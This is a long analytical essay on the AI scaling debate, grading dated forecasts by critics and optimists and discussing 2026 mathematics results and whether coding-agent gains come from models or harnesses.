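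Believers in scaling can reply that the gains from better methods and more compute multiply. If a new method makes each operation worth five old ones, a company that also buys ten times the compute gets the equivalent of 50 times as much. Comparing generations of models shows how much methods have improved, but seeing what scale adds requires comparing sizes within one generation. The larger version of Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 82% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68% for the small one.

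A narrower version of Hooker's argument still holds despite this reply. If the effects of compute and new ideas multiply, doubling either has the same effect, and a company should pay for whichever doubling costs less. Under the scaling laws, each further gain from compute costs more than the last. Nobody knows what the next good idea will cost, but everyone can copy it once it is public. Research also needs compute, because finding out whether an idea works at scale means running it at scale. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a note drawing on experience of training models, warns that scaling is also harder in practice than it sounds when described simply as bigger models and more compute.

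### What would count against each of them

Chollet's claims are the easiest to test. If a model mastered unfamiliar puzzles through pretraining alone, without reasoning at answer time, his account of what pretraining teaches would be wrong. If his foundation could no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, he would have to say that AGI had arrived, however it was built. Karpathy named particular abilities and estimated that they would take about a decade. An agent that learned how an office works and held down a job there in 2028 would show that his estimate was too long, much as the coding agents of December 2025 did for programming.

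Hooker's claim compares the gains from spending money on more compute with those from spending the same money on methods and data, so impressive new models do not refute it. It would be wrong if compute kept delivering larger gains. Companies usually change all three at once, so settling the question takes experiments that hold some of them fixed.

Sutskever's position is the hardest to test. He would be wrong if a hundredfold increase in scale alone produced a system that learned as well as a person, but companies are unlikely to enlarge their models that much without changing anything else. Because he has not said which idea is missing, he could say it was almost any new technique in a successful system. Amodei's broad version of scaling has the same weakness.

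## What the critics and the optimists predicted, and what happened

Some positions in this dispute are almost impossible to refute, but people on both sides have also made dated forecasts. A fair assessment uses each forecast's original wording and applies the same criteria to everyone. A forecast holds if its deadline has passed and events matched it, and it fails if events contradicted it. It is undecided if its deadline is still ahead or nobody has run the test it requires, and too vague to score if almost any outcome would fit it.

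### A moved table and a fox in lipstick

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun gave an example that his opponents have quoted ever since. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and that a model trained only on text would therefore never learn it, not even a hypothetical "GPT-5000".

The forecast failed within about a year, when chatbots began to answer the question correctly. LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone had written the fact down, but a model can work it out from the great deal people write about trays, carts and trains. His own example was in circulation by then, but the models also answered variations on it correctly. A question about a table does not test his wider claim that knowledge from text is not enough to control a body.

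The image generators of 2022 often mixed up which object belonged where, and Marcus took such errors as evidence that neural networks could not properly combine parts into a whole. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, thought larger models would stop making these errors. In June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 a model would get every detail right in at least three of five odd scenes, with ten attempts at each. One scene was an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick.

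Three months later Alexander announced that he had won with Google's Imagen. He had asked for robots because Imagen did not generate people, and readers disputed some of the details, so he retracted the announcement. In 2025 GPT-4o drew the scenes correctly and Vitor conceded, so Alexander's forecast was right. The bet does not show that size fixed the problem, because GPT-4o generates images differently from the 2022 models.

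Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Alexander had made a similar forecast in 2019. GPT-2 could not count past five without mistakes, but Alexander expected a very similar program with a thousand times the data and computing power to learn simple arithmetic. A year later, GPT-3 could do some arithmetic.

### Marcus on GPT-4 and on 2025

In December 2022, about three months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus published seven forecasts about it. Three clearly held: GPT-4 still made things up fluently, still reasoned unreliably about the physical and mathematical world, and was not AGI. Two more were too loosely worded to fail, namely that it would be reckless and hard to control and that aligning AI with human wishes would remain an unsolved problem. Marcus also predicted that people would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software, such as databases.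 That forecast did badly, since developers were doing so routinely within about a year, though often with checks around the model. It is still undecided whether Marcus was right that scaling alone would be useful only up to a point and that trustworthy AGI would need more built-in structure.

Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*, judged at the start of 2025 that the seven had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the last one pending. He also admitted some errors, such as overstating how disillusioned people would be with AI in 2024. He then made 25 forecasts for 2025. About half concern business, law or electricity. The others concern what AI would be able to do and whom it would replace:

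| Forecast for 2025 | His confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | High | Held |
| No single system does more than four of ten tasks he had listed | High | Undecided, since no judges tested it |
| Unreliability, false statements and reasoning errors "continue to haunt" generative AI | High | Too vague |
| Agents "far from reliable", except perhaps in very narrow uses | High | Mostly held, but coding agents improved sharply in December |
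| No humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the cartoon robot maid | High | Held |
| Few if any radiologists replaced | High | Held |
| Driverless cars only in a modest number of cities, mainly in the West | High | Mostly held, but Baidu was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by October, most of them in China |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the work force | High | Held |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator, still has trouble with physics | Medium | Held |
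| Neurosymbolic AI "much more prominent" | Medium | Too vague |
| Perhaps a large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important part | Low | Arguably held: in November Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude for most of the work of a spying campaign |
| Perhaps no "GPT-5 level" model | Low | Undecided: GPT-5 came out in August, and people disagreed about whether it was a great leap |

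This is a good record, but many of the forecasts were easy. A correct forecast is better evidence of skill when other people doubted it. One way to measure this is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that others gave to what happened. *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* on Metaculus shows that in November 2025 the forecasting site's users put AGI that year at 4%, the work force forecast at 99.9% and the cyberattack at 19%. Marcus therefore scored 0.06 bits for predicting no AGI, 0.001 for the work force forecast and 2.4 for the cyberattack, if it counts. Much was already known by November, so January's odds might have given him a higher score.

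The most interesting forecast is a qualification Marcus added to the last one. He wrote that there might be models like o1 that were good at tasks for which companies could create high-quality practice data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 at other tasks. Such models have become better at the first kind of task than he expected, and much of the current debate is about how much they have improved at the rest.

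Marcus was less careful a few months later. In April, he wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* (Marcus, 2025) that scaling had "run out". His evidence included Meta's disappointing Llama 4 and a study in which models did badly on Olympiad mathematics. OpenAI's loss curves contradict his claim about scaling, because they continued to fall into 2026. Models also improved at Olympiad mathematics, and in July 2025 one from Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

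### The bet on the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. The loser will donate to a charity the winner chooses, with Marcus risking $2,000 and Brundage $20,000.

At those odds Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning to break even. But each man has promised to give away his own sum whatever happens, so the result mainly decides who picks the charity. A panel that both men accept will judge. It may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, provided one could be built with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

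Seven of the tasks are things that capable people do:

- follow a new film
- follow a new novel
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description
- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The other three, with little or no human help, are Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries.

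The bet is still open, and no panel has ruled on any task. Brundage can lose two tasks and still win. If AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, he needs all eight of the others, including the discoveries and the bug-free code. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance early in 2025 and 85.5% by November. Both figures predate AI's mathematical results in 2026, which make two of the hardest-looking tasks, discoveries and machine-checkable proofs, much more plausible.

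The proof task comes from one of five forecasts that Marcus made for 2029. The prediction-market page *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* quotes his prediction that AI "will not be able to take arbitrary proofs" and make them checkable. That forecast has not been formally resolved but looks likely to fail. Another of the five concerned cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their own bet, partly because including them would have made it depend on advances in hardware, so its result won't be evidence for or against LeCun's objections.

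### The optimists by the same rule

Optimists have missed many dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September, and four had failed. The fifth correctly predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site picks the loudest predictions, so its results don't show how often optimists are right in general, but the forecasters include some of the most influential people in the field.

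| Who and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Failed |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Failed |
| Elon Musk, 2022 | AGI by 2029 | Undecided |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Failed |
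| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce | Failed according to the Ledger, but hedged |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Failed |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, 2026 | AGI within "the next couple years" | Undecided |

Musk's record is the worst. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against AGI by 2029, and could point out that his self-driving taxis had still not arrived. Tesla began giving paid rides in 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each passenger seat. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* recounts that Marcus offered Musk another bet in 2024, which an investor raised to $10 million. Musk did not take it.

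Altman hedged his prediction with "may", and anyone who excuses that word in Marcus's 2022 essay has to excuse it here too. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, roughly a year later than Amodei predicted. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying that the field was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, while Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said AGI already existed. Huang meant an agent that creates a briefly successful app, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero.

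Most of these failed forecasts are of events that may still happen. Nothing that happens later can make LeCun's "never" correct, so judging all the predictions by the same standard is a little unfair to the critics. But a forecast that always puts AGI two years away can never fail, so letting optimists move the date every time would be just as unfair.

### Mathematics in 2026

Nearly everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put 8% on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and 4% on one solving the hardest problem. An AI did win gold by 2025, but none solved the hardest problem until 2026, when several systems earned perfect scores. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no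 more than one of a list of milestones would be met before 2026. The prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning. Their list included mathematics tests, a robot that puts away clean dishes, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, and AI met the mathematics milestones first.

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) said that no single AI result was yet "a world-beating breakthrough". In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In July, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and mathematicians had checked the result by the next morning, according to Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*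 (2026). In September, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025.

The same month, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. On October 6 the company released more than 700 results.

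Later that month, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had reduced this to about 1.3ⁿ, but according to the hypothesis, there is some constant c greater than 1 such that every method needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case. The new algorithms need only 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so no such constant exists. Dozens of results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis was true.

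Then on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859 as a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard smooth formula estimates this number with an error of 38,263. The proof guarantees that, for all large x, the formula's error in estimating the number of primes below x is less than √x · ln x / (8π), which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion.

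Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several people have written separate versions of the kernel, so an error in one is unlikely to recur in another. The day after the release, the organizations behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof. A physics student's claim to have found a fatal flaw spread among AI skeptics (Singal 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*), but the proof held up.

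Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be settled so soon. In August Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than the week before. Days before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. According to Understanding AI, expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt lost an even-money bet that the hypothesis would remain unsolved through 2026. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus scolded an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve it. Marcus's criticism now looks mistaken, though he gave no dated forecast.

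These results rule out the claim that AI's abilities had stalled. If Marcus's 2022 essay was a forecast of imminent stagnation, as its title suggests, the forecast was wrong. But the results come from a group of related subjects, and the critics' replies mostly address that limitation.

### Did Claude need Alpöge?

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but he thought people were misreading it. A brilliant mathematician had guided the work over months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone.

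Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz reproduces, partly supports this. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the real situation resembling that setting. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline of the advances runs from October 6 to November 16, though the two had begun working on mathematics together earlier. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared them to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

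An earlier attempt with much less guidance also supports Marcus. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that in late July an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased Claude model to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and that it failed after trying more than 600 approaches. When the employee urged it to take a big leap of faith, it replied that stronger belief would not fix the problem.

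Yet that attempt produced an advance on a related question about the zeta function. Anthropic described it as an unintended by-product of the original request, and two of the company's mathematicians had to study Claude's work afterwards to understand what was new. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a clearer case. According to Anthropic's paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, though people had chosen the problem and built the model. Marcus's point may be correct about the Riemann proof, but it can't be a general rule about what AI needs in mathematics.

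### Deep Blue again

The proof reminded Marcus of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he called an amazing use of brute force that did not generalize to much else. The comparison is odd in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that do mathematics are general-purpose. GPT-6 Astra, for example, also writes software and mastered unfamiliar games in the ARC tests.

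The term "brute force" fits some of the results better than others. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. But the company also released ten results on long-standing open problems, all from an early version of Astra. It estimated that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total at its usual prices, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. That is about $200 per problem, less than a mathematician earns in a day at many universities.

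Others have used the same history to make the opposite point. Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", meaning a turning point. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, preferred a comparison with Move 37, which AlphaGo played in 2016 and which experts first took for a mistake and later admired.

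The right comparison for the Riemann proof depends on whether it contains ideas that people can use, and two weeks is too short a time to tell. Alpöge's attempt to write it out for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called slop. Maksym Radziwiłł, another New York mathematician, told Quanta that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Marcus wrote that, so far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. Alpöge disagrees, and wrote that Claude's suggestion about how many times to repeat a certain construction would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

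Lean can check whether a model's proof is right, and the proof also drew on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines in which people had already written out much of known mathematics for the computer. Marcus's best argument is that biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He can fairly say that he expected this, given the qualifications in his forecast for 2025.

Models don't need Lean to reason. Google's system earned its gold medal in 2025 with proofs in ordinary English, which human judges graded. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that ability came from training on problems with checkable answers, or whether the same training makes a model better at anything else.

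### Cars and dishwashers

On the same day as Marcus's post, LeCun replied to Elon Musk, who had greeted the proof as the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun wrote that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training (NDTV (2026) quotes the post in full). *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* shows that he was already using the example of the 17-year-old driver in 2024, before the proof, along with that of a ten-year-old who can fill a dishwasher.

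Level 5, the top of the car industry's scale, means a car can drive itself anywhere a person could, in any conditions. Robotaxis such as those of Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, are level 4. They need no driver, but only within areas and conditions that the company has approved. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the company's own count, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

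LeCun is right about level 5, but his post doesn't mention that robotaxis carry passengers every day, as some users pointed out to him. His remark about learning is stronger, since no company has a car that learns to drive in 20 hours. One user objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is true, but it could support LeCun's argument, because he says machines lack those years of seeing and moving.

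The evidence on household robots favors him more clearly. In the November 2026 test on a simulated humanoid, the leading models could hardly load a dishwasher. This is good evidence against Musk, since a superintelligence should do better. The result matters less to people who define AGI by intellectual tasks, because someone who could not lift a plate might still be a fine lawyer or scientist.

### Work that no machine can grade

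The third reply accepts more of the optimists' case than the other two. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard AI as a transformative technology. They also think there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

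Reviewers also reject most papers by people, so the AI papers should be compared with those of human researchers who had the same time and the same question. The result is still striking when set against AI's work in mathematics during the same months. It is also consistent with what several people told the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), which was that agents could find proofs but could not explain them well enough to write the paper.

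That blog offers some of the best public evidence on the gap, because its author wrote down forecasts for several kinds of task in January 2026, before the results came in, and scored them in August. Each kind had an easier task that the author thought 80% likely by the end of the year and a harder one at 20%:

| Kind of task | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest IMO problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: the mathematics done, the writing doubtful |
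| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player after 50 hours of a new card game: not done |
| Making games | Make a simple story game worth two hours of play: probably done | Make a very good one: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film good enough for a festival: not done |
| Organizing | Plan a child's party for 20 guests: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not done |

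Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, games were a bit ahead, and video and organizing were roughly on track. The kinds of work that are harder to check advanced about as fast as a rather bullish forecaster had expected, but mathematics advanced faster. Organizing a wedding is a useful example of work that is hard to check, because no part of it is intellectually hard. It takes weeks of dealing with caterers and guests, a mistake may not show until the day itself, and no program can grade the result.

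Programming is in between. A machine can test whether code runs, but it can't as easily test whether the code is worth having. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report on a study from October, which found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people spent the time saved on review. This could mean that the code isn't good enough to trust, or that companies have been slow to change how they review it. Kapoor and colleagues would expect slow change within companies to matter a great deal even if the models were excellent.

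### Results that would settle the question

The essayist Freddie deBoer refuses to treat any forecast about AI as evidence. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he proposed a three-year wager instead. But if Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions change slowly, even a very capable AI could have modest effects by then. Direct tests of AI's work would be better evidence of whether its success in mathematics carries over to other fields.

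Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test regularly with newer models. If reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper accept the agents' work about as often as that of good human researchers, the gap will have closed in the field that matters most for AI's own progress. Success with the books and screenplays in the Marcus–Brundage bet would show the same for writing, provided that the judges read them blind. A robot that clears up in a kitchen it has never seen, or a car that copes with a new country after a few days of driving there, would be comparable evidence against LeCun's objection. If AI keeps advancing in mathematics through 2027 but makes no progress on any of these tests, the critics' account of the gap will look much stronger.

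Even if a model passed every test, the reason would be unclear, since a company could have trained it on weddings and novels separately. A cleaner experiment would be to train one copy of a large model further on only mathematics and code with checkable answers, then have people blindly grade its research proposals, negotiations and fiction against those of an untouched copy. Cheng and colleagues' trial with two small models, which gave mixed results, is the nearest public equivalent. The leading companies could run the experiment at full scale. If the trained copy did clearly better, that would directly support Amodei's belief that such training generalizes. If it did no better, each new field would need its own training and its own way of telling good work from bad.

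## What produced the gains: more scale, or what the critics had asked for

Marcus's main evidence that his own ideas, not scaling, produced the recent gains is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code at the end of March 2026. In April, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argued from the code that Claude Code was better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. He pointed to print.ts, which he called a 3,167-line kernel. It has 486 branch points, where the program follows fixed if-then rules, nested up to 12 deep. He thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized it at once, and that Anthropic had written the rules because language models are too erratic to match patterns exactly. In a post on X that traeai copied, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

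### What the code does

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens when a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The program sends the request to the model with some background. The model responds with a request to use a tool, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. Ordinary code checks that request against permission rules, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the task is done. Because the model can take in only so much text at once, the program has five ways of shortening the history before each call.

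This loop is in a different file, query.ts. The code Marcus singled out mostly runs Claude Code without an interactive window and handles tasks such as logins, interruptions and plug-ins. It is hand-written logic, like most of the code in ordinary software such as an email program.

In this design, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the model chooses the actions and the harness carries them out. Claude Code gives the model no explicit planning structure, on the premise that stronger models benefit more from a good working environment than from constraints. Other products, such as the agent framework LangGraph, route the work through steps a developer laid out in advance, which makes them closer to classical AI than Claude Code is.

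*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes Claude Code as fairly prescriptive, with separate phases for research, synthesis, implementation and verification, while OpenAI's Codex originally left the organization of the work to the model. The two have since grown more alike. But both did well on realistic benchmarks, so a large amount of hand-written structure does not seem to be essential.

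### What counts as neurosymbolic

Some programmers accused Marcus of first claiming that language models are the wrong approach, then retreating to the much weaker claim that they need to call other programs. This is partly unfair, because in 2018 he had already written that deep learning was not "a universal solvent" but one tool among many, and had recommended joining it to symbolic systems. His 2020 article *The Next Decade in AI* also defined hybrids broadly, counting Google Search and a robot hand that solved Rubik's cubes among them.

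In the 2020 article, though, Marcus asked for much more than a hybrid. Combining networks with symbols was the first of four steps. The others were a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, machinery for reasoning with it, and explicit models of the world that the system would keep up to date. Marcus acknowledges this in the Claude Code essay, writing that the first step has happened and the other three will follow.

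He has also been fairly specific about who should do what. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he described hybrids in which neural networks recognize patterns and classical techniques do other work. The systems he cites divide the work in very different ways:

| System | Neural network | Symbolic part |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Suggests a point or line to add to a diagram | Derives what follows |
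| AlphaProof | Proposes the steps of a proof | Checks them in Lean |
| Chatbot with a code interpreter | Writes a program | Runs it |
| Claude Code | Chooses each action and writes the code | Carries out the actions, checks permissions, shortens the history |

His best example is AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in 2024. On 30 geometry problems from mathematical Olympiads, GPT-4 solved none and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 by itself. The engine solved 25 when a specially trained network suggested what to add to the diagrams. The system needed both parts to reach that score, and the symbolic engine did much of the reasoning.

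In the other three systems the network does most of the reasoning, and the symbolic part executes or checks the result. Checking matters a great deal. It supplies the reward in AlphaProof's training, and mathematicians trust the Riemann proof because Lean checked it. But AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry together reached only the silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, and a year later Google's system won gold without Lean.

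If "neurosymbolic" covers any network that calls a program, it covers AlphaGo, which used tree search. But search is also one of the two methods that Sutton says scale without limit. Marcus and Sutton could then both cite AlphaGo's success as proof of their views, so it would not help decide between them.

### Why 98.4% of the code is not 98.4% of the credit

Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.6% of Claude Code's codebase is AI decision logic and the rest is operational infrastructure. The estimate comes from what they call community analysis of the leaked source. The engineer yoichiozaki puts the codebase at about 512,000 lines, so the decision logic would be roughly 8,000 lines.

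The figure can't be used to divide the credit between harness and model, because it counts lines in the codebase and the model isn't there. The model's parameters are on Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code reaches them over the internet, so the line count would be the same however good or bad the model was.

Many of the lines also have nothing to do with whether the agent solves a problem. A product needs them to request permission, save sessions or draw the screen, but they barely affect benchmark scores. Length is also a poor guide to the code's value, because messy code is usually longer than it needs to be, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic code "a mess".

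yoichiozaki makes the same point about line counts and adds that the harness would collapse with a weaker model, though without giving any data. A test from 2023 supports this. AutoGPT put GPT-4 in a loop with tools, memory and a list of goals, much as coding agents do now. On the easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, GPT-4 scored 9% without help and 14% inside AutoGPT, while people scored 94%. On questions of medium difficulty AutoGPT made it worse, with 0.4% instead of 2.6%.

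### Crossing models with harnesses

Researchers can separate the two causes by running an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness, which gives four scores. The score is a with both old, b with only the model new, c with only the harness new, and d with both new. The gain from the model alone is b − a, the gain from the harness alone is c − a, and d − b − c + a is the effect that appears only when both change. If that last number is large, there is no single answer to which of the two caused the improvement.

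Something close to this experiment exists for CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, published scores for four Claude models, each in the benchmark's own general-purpose harness and in Claude Code:

| Model (2025) | Benchmark's harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
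| Sonnet 4 (May) | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September) | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.1 (August) | 51% | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 (November) | 42% | 78% |

On the 45 tasks, changing only the Sonnet model added five solved tasks, changing only the harness added six, and changing both added 13, so the gains nearly add up. For the larger Opus models, either change alone lost four tasks, but both together gained 12. A loss of four tasks could be chance, but the gain of 16 from changing the model inside the new harness, Claude Code, is hard to explain that way. A test of Opus 4.5 only in the older harness would have shown no improvement over the previous model.

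The automatic grading was also too strict. When people checked the answers, the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code rose to about 95%. Kapoor's team did not correct all the other scores in the same way, so the scores in the table are better for comparison than the corrected one.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores allow the same two-by-two comparison. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in the old harness and an estimated 30% in the new one, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%. Changing only the model added 55 points, changing only the harness added about 22, and changing both added 15 more than the sum of those gains. The model mattered more here, though the new harness raised Astra from a moderate score to a nearly perfect one.

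Another comparison changes the model but keeps the harness, the software around it, fixed. mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines from the team behind the programming benchmark SWE-bench, gives a model little more than a command line. With it, GPT-4o solved 21.6% of 500 real software problems and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 with its own setup, so nearly all of the gain over GPT-4o did not require a large harness. Some of the gain may come from memorization, since the problems are public. OpenAI stopped using this test in 2026 partly because models could recite some of the solutions.

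GPT-4o had the same command line as Opus 4.5, so the command line cannot explain why Opus 4.5 did so much better. Marcus could still correctly reply that a command line is symbolic too, and a model without one could not have fixed anything.

In February 2026 the software company LangChain raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the harness and not the model. One change made the agent check its work before it finished, and another warned it when it kept editing the same file. These rules are useful, but much of the improved harness was plain-English advice to the model, which is hardly classical symbolic AI.

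Companies increasingly train models for their harnesses, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, ran four Claude models in a single version of Claude Code, which isolates the effect of the model. It ran OpenAI's models in Codex, so a comparison between the two companies changes both the model and the harness. According to the paper, the model in Codex was also trained to summarize its own history and continue in a fresh context. In Claude Code, the harness largely handles shortening the history.

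Researchers who compare current products will also tend to give the harness more credit than researchers who look at progress over several years. Liu and colleagues expect the harness to become the main difference between coding agents as leading models become more similar. That could well happen even if better models produced most of the progress, because a model that every competitor can use gives none of them an advantage.

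### A better model is not always a bigger one

A new model's gains don't necessarily come from scaling, because a developer can improve a model with better methods and data as well as with more computation. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵, so these models used less than about five times as much computation as GPT-4.

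Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOPs for training most of the year's Claude models includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). He also said he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently than its rivals, though he had not seen their figures.

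Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have practically the same pretraining loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, IT之家 reported. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's pretraining also improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models.

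In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from then on, seven times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

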